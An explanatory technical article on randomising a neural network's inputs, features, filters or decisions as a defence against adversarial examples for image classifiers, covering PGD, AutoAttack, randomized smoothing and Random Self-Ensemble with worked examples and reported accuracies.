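# Randomising a neural network's features, filters and decisions as a defence against adversarial examples

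## Adversarial examples and the places where a network can be randomised

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, gets it wrong. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look identical to a person, one of which a neural network labels a piano. Face recognition, malware detection and self-driving cars use neural networks, and the discovery of adversarial examples set off a long search for defences. One family of defences randomises the inside of the network, for example by adding noise to its intermediate results or replacing some of its weights with random ones. The network that receives the attacker's image then differs slightly from the version the attacker used to design it.

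### One image through a small network

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a network small enough to follow from end to end. It classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. The network receives each image as a grid of 784 numbers between 0 and 1.

The first layer holds 32 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, a few pixels across, that the layer slides over the image. At every position the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. For a filter $R$ with side $r$, and an input $x$ with $d$ channels (one for a grey image, three for a colour one), the output at position $(p,q)$ is

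$$z(p,q)=\sum_{c=1}^{d}\;\sum_{0\le a,b<r}R_c(a,b)\,x_c(p+a,\,q+b).$$

Here $R_c$ and $x_c$ are the parts of the filter and input for channel $c$. The outputs form a grid called a feature map, with large values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Thirty-two filters give 32 feature maps. Networks of this kind usually set the negative values to zero. This one then keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of every map.

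The next layer treats the 32 maps as an image with 32 channels and runs 64 filters over it. After another halving, a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, condenses the maps into a feature vector of 1,024 numbers. The last layer turns this vector into ten logits, which are raw scores, one per digit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ into positive numbers $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ that add up to 1, and the decision is the digit with the highest score. After ordinary training, this network labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly.

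The cross-entropy loss $L=-\log p_y$ is large when the network gives the true label $y$ a low score. During training, a backward pass through the layers computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can also use gradients, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the loss.

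### How an attacker finds one

The problem is trivial unless the attacker's changes to an image are limited. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If the classifier correctly labels an image $x$ as $c$, a valid image $z$ is an adversarial example when the classifier gives it a label other than $c$ and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\epsilon$.

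The most common distance, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, so $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value separately. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 8/255 as the standard limit for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. This is eight steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3.

The crudest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step: every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. That single step cut the digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects itself as it goes:

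$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and can change by at most 8, in steps of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

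PGD usually starts from a random point inside the limit, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than PGD. This assumes that the attacker computes gradients on the same network that will later label the image, and randomised defences are meant to break that assumption.

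### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

The best-established defence involves no randomness in use. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the current model and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a game between two optimisers,

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

in which the inner maximum is the attacker's problem, solved approximately by PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the result. On CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps per training image, so each update costs roughly eight times the usual computation. The trained network had a clean accuracy (the share of unattacked images it labels correctly) of 87.3%, where the same architecture reaches 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share still correct under a stated attack and limit, was 45.8% against 20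 steps of PGD at the limit of 8.

Robust accuracy is only as good as the attack behind it. PGD has settings, and an evaluator who chooses them badly gets a flattering number. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the choices away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its own step size when progress stalls;
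- the same procedure on a different loss, based on a ratio of differences between logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores and no gradients.

The extra loss guards against the cross-entropy gradient disappearing when a network is extremely confident. The gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD then has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack left 79.67% of the images correctly classified because it had lost its gradient, while the attack on the ratio loss left 41.16%. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is an obvious concern for any defence whose purpose is to spoil gradients.

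AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. For random classifiers, they average 20 gradients before each step of the PGD attacks (a technique called expectation over transformation) and report the mean accuracy over five runs. They leave out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw can make the attack fail.

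In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the AutoAttack results of 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such defences. At the 8/255 limit, they average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28% respectively. On average, these models are 7.59 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. To be worthwhile, a randomised defence has to improve on figures like these or add to them.

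### What the attacker knows

These percentages mean little without a description of the attacker. The adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows, and researchers usually distinguish three levels of knowledge.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture, its weights and the code of any defence. If the classifier is random, this attacker also knows how it generates its random numbers, but cannot know the numbers before they are generated. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full scores or just the predicted label. A grey-box attacker knows everything except some secret. Li and colleagues warn that this secret differs from paper to paper, so each use of "grey-box" needs to be defined.

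Attacks are much more effective when the attacker knows the network's exact weights. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of images correctly when the attacker altered them with seven PGD steps computed on the network itself. It classified 64.2% correctly when the attacker computed the same seven steps on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images.

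### Four places for randomness

*Machine Learning Through Cryptographic Glasses* (Taran et al., 2020) lists four things that a defender can randomise: the input, the feature vectors, the filters, and the parameters of the decision function. Each has a specific place in the digit network.

Randomising the input means randomly altering the 784 pixel values before they reach the first layer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, did this with photographs from ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then placed it at random inside a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible results per image. They added these two steps as layers in front of existing networks, without retraining them. On 5,000 images that every network had labelled correctly, accuracy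 fell only to between 97.3% and 99.3%. A strong attack by an attacker who did not know about the random layers reduced the original Inception-v3 network's accuracy to 0%. With the layers added, the network labelled 96.9% of the same attacked images correctly.

Everything else on the list happens deeper in the network. To randomise the features, a defender adds noise to the 32 or 64 feature maps, or to the 1,024 numbers of the feature vector, or deletes some of them at random. To randomise the filters, the defender makes the weights $R$ in the convolution sum random. Dong and Xu did this in 2023 by replacing part of a network's learned filters with random ones and training only the remaining weights, as *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes. To randomise the decision, the defender leaves the features as they are and introduces randomness between the logits and the answer. *Random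 Logit Scaling* (2026), for example, multiplies all the logits by a random factor, which changes the confidence scores but not the winning label.

Taran and colleagues cite earlier work only for the input and the features, so the other places on their list were unexplored. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts randomised defences into inputs, intermediate features and parameters, with no separate category for the decision. These categories overlap a little. Convolution is linear, so if a defender adds noise $N$ to a filter $R$, the feature map for an image $x$ becomes $R*x+N*x$, the usual map plus noise that depends on the image. In that sense, randomising filters is one way to randomise features.

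### Fresh and keyed randomness

A defender also has to choose when to draw the random numbers. A draw is one sample of them, such as one pattern of noise or one set of filter values.

With fresh randomness, the network makes a new random draw every time it runs. In the resizing defence, for example, a photograph submitted twice will probably reach the network at two different sizes and positions, which even the defender cannot predict. The same image can therefore get different labels on different runs.

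With keyed randomness, the defender draws the random values once, from a secret key, and keeps them for both training and use. Taran and colleagues built a classifier that works this way. It converts the image into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, and divides the frequencies into four blocks. In one block, a secret string of plus and minus signs determines which values change sign. For a 32 × 32 image, the string has 256 entries per block. The classifier then converts the frequencies back into an image and labels it. Because the classifier was trained on images with the same sign flips, the flips are unpredictable only to someone without the key.

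This choice is independent of where the network is randomised. Dong and Xu drew new filters for each training example and again when the network was used, whereas *Distributional Adversarial Loss* tests networks whose random filters stay fixed from the start of training. A fixed draw counts as a key only if the defender keeps it secret.

Omidi and colleagues describe the general aim of fresh randomness as making the gradients that attackers depend on unreliable. The loss is $L(\theta,x,y;r)$, where $r$ is the random draw. The attacker computes a gradient with one draw $r$, and the network labels the finished image with another draw $r'$ that the attacker has never seen. Xie and colleagues expected this to weaken many-step attacks most, since those tend to overfit to the network they target.

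Taran and colleagues observe that attacker and defender normally have the same training data, so an attacker who also knows the architecture and training method can learn nearly the same decision boundaries. This leaves the defender with no "information advantage". Keyed randomness is meant to create one by using a secret key, an idea taken from cryptography. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public, so the attacker may know the whole design and train a copy, but only with a different key. Taran and colleagues add that any such advantage requires the defender to build the randomisation into the classifier, because a classifier trained without it treats it as noise and loses accuracy.

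## Why a classifier that was not prepared for the randomness loses accuracy

An uninformed classifier is one that the defender trains without the randomisation but runs with it. Taran and colleagues say its accuracy drops "unavoidably" because it treats the randomisation as noise. They also mention a separate problem, which is that a random change can move an image into another class. Even a classifier trained with the noise will probably then misclassify the image, because the image now looks like an ordinary member of the other class.

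Retraining can help a classifier that misinterprets the noise, but it cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. An example small enough to work by hand shows how much each problem can reduce accuracy.

### Two features and one source of noise

Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes, A and B, using two features. Each feature averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. They are equally reliable, so the best rule is to add them with equal weights and answer A when the sum is positive. In class A the sum averages 2 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=0.71$, so the classifier mistakes A for B only when the sum falls more than 2.83 standard deviations below its average. Class B is symmetric, so the overall accuracy is $\Phi(2.83)=99.8\%$, where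 $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$.

Now the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the first feature. The sum still averages 2 in class A, but its standard deviation grows to $\sqrt{0.25+4+0.25}=2.12$. The uninformed classifier keeps its equal weights, and its accuracy drops to $\Phi(2/2.12)=82.7\%$.

Equal weights are a poor choice for this data, because one feature is now much less reliable than the other. For independent Gaussian features, the best weight is proportional to the gap between the class averages divided by the variance. The first feature now has a variance of 4.25 and the second still has 0.25, so the second should get 17 times the weight. A classifier refitted in this way, which knows the distribution of the noise but not the draw, reaches

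$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4.25}+\tfrac{1}{0.25}}\right)=\Phi(2.06)=98.0\%.$$

The second feature alone would give 97.7%, so what the refitted classifier has mostly learned is to ignore the first.

If the classifier is also given the noise value drawn for each image, it can do better still. It subtracts that value, say −3.1, to recover the original feature, which restores the accuracy to 99.8%.

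The noise lowers the uninformed classifier's accuracy by 17.1 percentage points. Of these, 15.3 come from mismatch, because the weights suit data that the classifier no longer receives. Training on noisy data removes this part. The other 1.8 points come from lost information, which no choice of weights can recover from a single noisy reading. Only giving the classifier the random draw removes both losses.

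How much of the loss retraining can recover depends on where the noise is added. If the defender had added the same amount of independent noise to both features, accuracy would have fallen to 75.4%. Equal weights would still have been the best choice, so retraining would have recovered none of the loss.

A classifier can adapt more easily to a random draw that never changes. Suppose the defender adds exactly +3 to the first feature of every image, in training and in use. The sum now averages 5 in class A and 1 in class B, so the classes are as far apart as before. A classifier trained on the shifted data learns to put its threshold at 3 instead of 0, and gets 99.8% accuracy without being told the draw. A classifier that was not trained on the shifted data would keep its threshold at 0 and label 92% of class B as A, which lowers its overall accuracy to about 54%. Taran and colleagues call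 this kind of fixed shift a stationary "bias" and rely on it in key-based diversified aggregation, their defence that gives each of several classifiers its own secret perturbation.

High clean accuracy is not evidence of protection, however. Subtracting the noise, or moving the threshold by 3 to match the shift, produces a classifier that gives every input the same label as the undefended one, so any adversarial example that fools the undefended classifier also fools this one. A keyed defence protects a network only if training gives it different decision boundaries from those of the undefended network. This can happen when a deep network trains on transformed images, but not in this linear example.

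The word "unavoidably" is also too strong. When Xie and colleagues randomly resized photographs, networks that had never trained on the resized versions lost at most 2.7 points of accuracy, and random scaling of the logits doesn't reduce accuracy at all. An unprepared classifier loses accuracy when the randomness disturbs something its decision depends on, as noise inside a deep network usually does.

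### How the mismatch grows in a deep network

In the two-feature example, the noise averages zero, and so does its effect on the sum. If the sum without noise is positive, the noisy sum is therefore positive more than half the time. A defender could bring even the uninformed classifier back to 99.8% accuracy by running it enough times and taking a majority vote. The noise's effect does not average out this way in deep networks, because they are not linear.

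One reason is the ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. Suppose a unit has the value $\mu$ before the ReLU and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its average output is then

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma)+\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. A unit at exactly 0 outputs 0 without noise. With noise of standard deviation 1, it outputs $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$ on average. The ReLU turns the negative draws into zeros, which leaves nothing to cancel the positive ones. The average shift is about 0.08 for a unit at +1 or −1 and less than 0.01 at +2 or −2. It is always upwards.

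These small shifts can add up in the next layer. Suppose a unit receives 100 such outputs, each with a weight of 0.1. Its average value rises by $100\times0.1\times0.40=4.0$. The random fluctuations partly cancel each other, so their standard deviation is only 0.58, about a seventh of the shift. Real layers have weights of both signs, which cancel much of the shift, but whatever remains is systematic. Averaging the outputs over repeated runs therefore removes the fluctuations but not the shift.

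Batch normalisation, another common component, adds a mismatch of its own. It rescales the values $z$ in each channel according to

$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-m}{\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}}+\beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the current batch of images. The layer also stores running averages of both, and uses those once training is over. Suppose a channel has a stored variance of 1 and the defender adds noise with a variance of 4. The actual variance is now 5, but the layer still divides by $\sqrt{1}$. Later layers receive values that vary 2.24 times as widely as the ones they trained on.

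A network trained with the noise stores a variance of 5 and produces values of the right size, although only a fifth of their variance comes from the image. As in the two-feature result, training removes the mismatch but does not restore the missing information. The defender could also run some images through the ordinary network with the noise on and store new values of $m$ and $v$. This would correct the scale without changing any weights, but the weights would still rely on features that the noise has made unreliable.

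Each later layer can then enlarge or shrink the error it receives. Over ten layers, enlarging the error by 20% per layer multiplies it by 6.2, while shrinking it by 20% per layer leaves about a tenth of it. Training with noise rewards a network for shrinking the errors that the noise causes, but ordinary training does not.

### Pretrained classifiers under Gaussian noise

How bad this gets in practice is clear from Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*. They took image classifiers that other people had trained in the ordinary way, or that they had trained that way themselves, and added Gaussian noise to the pixels. Their purpose was to use randomised smoothing, a method that gives a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations. It classifies many noisy copies of an image $x$ and returns the most common answer:

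$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer. This radius is an $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.32. With a vote of 60% to 40%, it is only 0.06. The method works with any classifier in principle, but a classifier that noise confuses gets almost no guarantee.

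The following table gives the clean accuracy of the smoothed classifiers. Each entry uses the noise level that gave the best guarantee at that radius. Guarantees for larger radii generally need more noise, so the noise level may differ between the rows of a column.

| Dataset and preparation | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 49% | 12% | 0% |
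| ImageNet, same network behind a denoiser | 67% | 60% | 38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained with noise | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-110 | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, same network behind a denoiser | 72% | 62% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 trained with noise | 77% | 77% | 65% |

The ordinary network scores hardly better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, even though Salman and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate the vote. For most images, the noise made some wrong label the most likely answer, which is what systematic shifts inside the network would produce. If the noise had only varied the answers and left the right label the most likely, a vote of that size would have picked the right label.

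The denoiser is a second neural network that receives the noisy image and passes a cleaned version to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two training goals. One was to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. The other, which they call the stability objective, was to make the classifier give the cleaned image the same label as the original. Denoisers trained for stability left strange artefacts in the pictures but produced better guarantees than denoisers trained only to match pixels, so a picture that looks clean to a person is not always the best input for the classifier.

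Training for stability requires gradients through the classifier, which a customer of a commercial image-recognition service cannot compute. Salman and colleagues therefore also trained denoisers against substitute networks. On ImageNet this worked nearly as well, with clean accuracies of 69%, 56% and 34% at the three radii in the table. On CIFAR-10, where they used 14 substitutes, the accuracies were 81%, 68% and 21%, so the approach failed at the highest noise levels. They then put denoisers in front of the services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, tested 100 images on each, and found that the guarantees improved for all four.

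The defender still has to train a denoiser, which took about 51 hours on four graphics processors for the ImageNet one used with ResNet-50. The denoiser doesn't have access to the random draw either, so it can only estimate the original image from patterns learned in training. Even the networks trained with noise lose accuracy as the noise increases, down to 50% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, and lost information is a likely reason.

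Denoising can also leave a mismatch because the classifier was trained on clean images but now receives denoised ones. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), this affects a later version of the method that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. Removing the noise over several steps is slow, and errors accumulate until the result differs substantially from the clean image.

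These figures are for noise in the input. Noise that a defender adds to a feature map halfway through a network never passes through the earlier layers, and a denoiser at the front cannot remove it. The collapse of ordinary networks shows that the effect of mismatch can be severe, but not how much accuracy a network would lose to a given amount of feature noise. The paper on Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), a defence that adds noise inside the network, tested this more directly by switching the noise on only at test time.

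### Noise followed by a filter

A defender can use an ordinary image filter instead of training a denoiser. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, add Gaussian noise to the image and then pass it repeatedly through a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those that are farther away or differ more in brightness or colour. In the first pass, a neighbour whose brightness differs by 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale gets about 88% of the weight of an identical one, and a neighbour that differs by 0.5 gets practically none. Small random differences therefore average out, while the edges of objects stay sharp.

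The filter has no trained parameters, but the method does not avoid retraining. Stalder and colleagues trained their networks with both the noise and the filter in place. Even so, their tests separate several of the effects in the two-feature example. They used EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

- The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 74.5%. Under Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.03, a standard deviation of about 44 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, it got 31.9%.
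- A network trained and used with noise of nearly the same strength (a variance of 0.032) got 68.5%.
- A network trained on filtered images, without any noise, had a clean accuracy of 69.0%. When the researchers added noise with a variance of 0.03 to its inputs, it got 60.3%.

Noise thus lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 42.6 points, but lowered that of a network trained with noise by only 6.0, so most of the ordinary network's loss came from the mismatch between its training and the noisy test conditions. More surprisingly, an untrained filter gave a network trained without noise much of the benefit of noise training. However, that network had been trained on filtered images, and these results do not show that the filter would help an ordinary pretrained network as much.

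The network that applied noise and then the filter, in both training and use, had a clean accuracy of 67.9%. The combination lost 6.6 points, less than the 11.5 points that the separate losses from noise and filtering add up to. Perhaps both destroy much of the same fine detail. Stalder and colleagues expected this order to give better clean accuracy than filtering first, because the filter can then remove some of the noise. Filtering first scored 67.5%, a difference too small to show which order is better. On ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the ordinary network scored 87.9% and the network with noise and filter scored 86.6%.

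The filter mainly improved robust accuracy. Against a PGD attack that averaged its gradients over two draws, the CIFAR-10 network with noise alone kept 12.0% accuracy, and the network with both noise and the filter kept 18.9%. Running the filter 50 times at test time, instead of the 10 times used in training, raised this to 30.8% and left clean accuracy at 67.4%. Two draws are very few for this kind of attack, so an attacker who averaged over more might well do better.

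Stalder and colleagues also combined the method with adversarial training. Their longest-trained medium-sized network went from 90.12% to 90.52% clean accuracy, so with preparation the noise no longer reduced clean accuracy. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 64.40% to 73.08%, or to 70.9% when the attack averaged over the randomness.

They suspected that some of the improvement was gradient masking by the filter, and built an attack to get around it. The attack leaves out the noise and computes its gradients on the filtered image. They reasoned that because the noise has zero mean, the filtered image is the exact average of what the network receives. This would be true of a linear filter, but the bilateral filter is nonlinear, so, as with the ReLU, noise that averages zero before the filter need not average zero after it. Their attack therefore only approximates one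 that averages over real draws of the noise, and the protection that remained against it (at least 5.5 points at the standard limit) may be slightly overstated.

### Perturbations that the defender can undo

A classifier that receives the random draw can subtract the noise from a feature. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary pretrained networks. It uses small shifts of the image instead of noise, and can approximately reverse their effect on the features.

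Stochastic resonance is a technique from physics and signal processing in which deliberate disturbances, followed by averaging, can reveal detail that a single coarse measurement misses. Suppose a thermometer shows only whole degrees and the true temperature is 20.3. It will show 20 every time. If someone adds a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5 to the temperature before each reading, it will show 20 in 70% of cases and 21 in 30%, so the average is 20.3.

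Lao and colleagues shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to $d$ in each direction. This gives $(2d+1)^2$ copies, or 49 when $d=3$. They run each copy through the network as far as a chosen layer, shift the resulting feature map back by the same distance, and average the maps:

$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{g_i}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

Here $g_i$ shifts the image, $\phi$ computes the features and $A_{g_i}$ realigns them with the original image. The rest of the network then runs once, on the averaged features. Feature maps are often coarser than the image, so for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, the method first enlarges the map to the size of the image and shrinks it again after averaging.

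This requires no training, and clean accuracy barely changes. With $d=3$, an ordinary vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet went from 74.90% to 75.16%, and an ordinary ResNet-50's on CIFAR-10 went from 93.26% to 93.64%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 went from 85.02% to 84.93%. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so shifting its input mostly shifts its output, which the defender can undo. Rotations are harder to undo because a rotated image no longer fits the pixel grid. When Lao and colleagues tried rotations on a ResNet-50, the realigned features in every part of the network matched the originals less well than they did with shifts. At $d=3$ the network also withstood attacks less well than with shifts.

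If the realignment were perfect, the defence would do nothing, because every realigned map would be identical to the original, for attacked and clean images alike, and the average would still contain the attack. The method depends on the attacker's perturbation affecting the features differently after each shift, while the image's content affects them in roughly the same way. Lao and colleagues point out that if the effects of the perturbation are uncorrelated, averaging $N$ copies reduces their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so 49 copies would reduce it to a seventh.

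Their own measurements suggest a smaller reduction. In a vision transformer under attack, the average correlation between these effects ranged from 0.09 to 0.41, depending on the layer. If the effects are similar in size and have a correlation of $\rho$, the fraction that remains is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

For 49 copies this comes to between 33% and 65%, a useful reduction but far short of a seventh.

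The form of the method that Lao and colleagues tested also involves no randomness. It uses every shift up to the limit, so the same image always gets the same label, and an attacker who knows the defence can compute gradients through all 49 copies. Against 100 steps of PGD, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 46.37% robust accuracy without the defence. With the defence, it kept 55.17% if the attacker ignored the defence and 52.39% if the attacker took it into account. About 2.8 points of the gain therefore depended on the attacker ignoring the defence, and about six points remained when the attacker did not. Lao and colleagues consider the informed attack impractical on standard hardware because it needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory for a single ImageNet-sized image, but many ordinary graphics cards have more than that.

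## Noise added to feature maps during training and use

A network usually needs to be trained with the same kind of noise that is added in use, so a defender can leave the noise on throughout. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that does this with noise inside the network. Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) uses a fixed amount of noise, while several later defences learn how much to add.

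### Random Self-Ensemble step by step

RSE puts a noise layer before every convolution. The layer adds independent Gaussian noise to each value that passes through it. Liu and colleagues mostly tested RSE on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. They set the noise's standard deviation to 0.2 before the first convolution, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and to 0.1 before the others.

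Each training step draws new noise for every noise layer, computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of labelled images with that noise in place, and updates the weights. To label an image after training, the network runs several times with new noise each time, adds up the softmax probabilities, and outputs the label with the highest total.

Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) is named after ensembles, which combine the predictions of separately trained networks. Ensembles tend to be more robust than single networks, but they take up a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, an early image classifier: one copy needs 240 megabytes, so 100 copies need 24 gigabytes. RSE stores only one set of weights and gets a different network each time it draws new noise. More draws take longer to run, but clean accuracy stops improving after about 10.

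They compared four versions of VGG-16 to find out which parts of the method matter. The version with noise added only during use got about 20% accuracy without any attack, compared with 92% for the ordinary network and 10% for guessing. Averaging over many draws of the noise did not prevent this drop, just as it had not for Salman and colleagues' pretrained networks. The version with noise added only during training had good clean accuracy but did worse under weak attacks than the version with noise during both training and use.

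*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar collapse in accuracy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 at test time reduced a network to random guessing, and training with noise restored its accuracy on clean images. Raising the standard deviation to 0.07 made the network more robust but less accurate on those images.

Liu and colleagues attacked RSE with the method of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which looks for an image $x$ that minimises

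$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2+c\,g(x),\qquad g(x)=\max\Big\{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}.$$

The first term keeps $x$ close to the original $x_0$. The second falls as the true label's logit $z_y$ drops relative to the other labels' logits, and stops falling once $z_y$ is behind by $\kappa$. A larger $c$ puts more weight on fooling the network relative to staying close. Under this attack, which took the randomness into account, the undefended VGG-16 kept 8.93% accuracy at $c=0.03$ and RSE kept 86.06%. At $c=0.2$, the figures were 2.19% and 34.75%.

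Averaging over 50 draws of the noise, rather than using a single draw, raised accuracy by about eight points under weaker attacks but lowered it under the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that a strong attack succeeds on most draws, so the average is reliably wrong, while a single draw still has some chance of being right.

They also report that adversarial training with PGD was slightly more robust than RSE but took about ten times as long. Other researchers' figures are less favourable to RSE. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, list it at 87.5% clean accuracy and 40% under PGD attack, compared with 87% and 46.1% for an adversarially trained network of a different design. Li and colleagues, two of whom had worked on RSE, later wrote that RSE sacrifices a "non-negligible amount of accuracy".

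### Why training with the noise works

Let $p_r$ be the probability that the network gives the true label under the draw $r$. RSE's training minimises the average of the losses $-\log p_r$. In use, however, the network averages the probabilities first, so the loss that matters is $-\log$ of the average. Jensen's inequality relates the two. Because $-\log$ is a convex function,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[-\log p_r\big]\;\ge\;-\log\mathbb{E}_r\big[p_r\big].$$

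Suppose two noise draws are equally likely, and the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.3 under the other. The losses are 0.11 and 1.20, which average 0.65. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. Training reduces the average loss, and the loss of the averaged probability can never be higher than that.

An average loss below $\log 2\approx0.69$ guarantees the right answer for an image, because the averaged probability of the true label is then above one half and no other label can have a higher one. The image in the example meets this condition even though one of its draws favours other labels.

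The inequality also holds for a network trained without noise, but it is not useful there. Ordinary training lowers $-\log p_0$, the loss with the noise switched off, which does not appear in the inequality. Both sides can be large while $-\log p_0$ is close to zero, as happened with the version that added noise only during use.

Liu and colleagues then replace the true label on the right-hand side with the label that the network predicts. The resulting bound is valid, but it applies to the network's confidence, so a network that is confidently wrong also satisfies it. The version with the true label is therefore the useful one. Neither version shows that the network resists attacks, because training lowers the average loss on the images it uses, which are clean unless the defender adds attacked ones.

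### Does the noise make the network smoother?

For robustness, Liu and colleagues offer a second argument. They expand the loss around zero noise. The first-order term averages out because the noise has zero mean, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_r[L(r)]\approx L(0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_r^2L(0)\big).$$

The trace adds up the curvature of the loss along each noise value. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss is convex and replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the loss can change. They conclude that training with noise amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on this constant. A smaller constant would make the network harder to attack, because a small change to the image could not raise the loss by much.

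The replacement doesn't work in general, because a function can be steep without being curved. A straight line with a slope of 100 has no curvature, so the trace would not penalise it.

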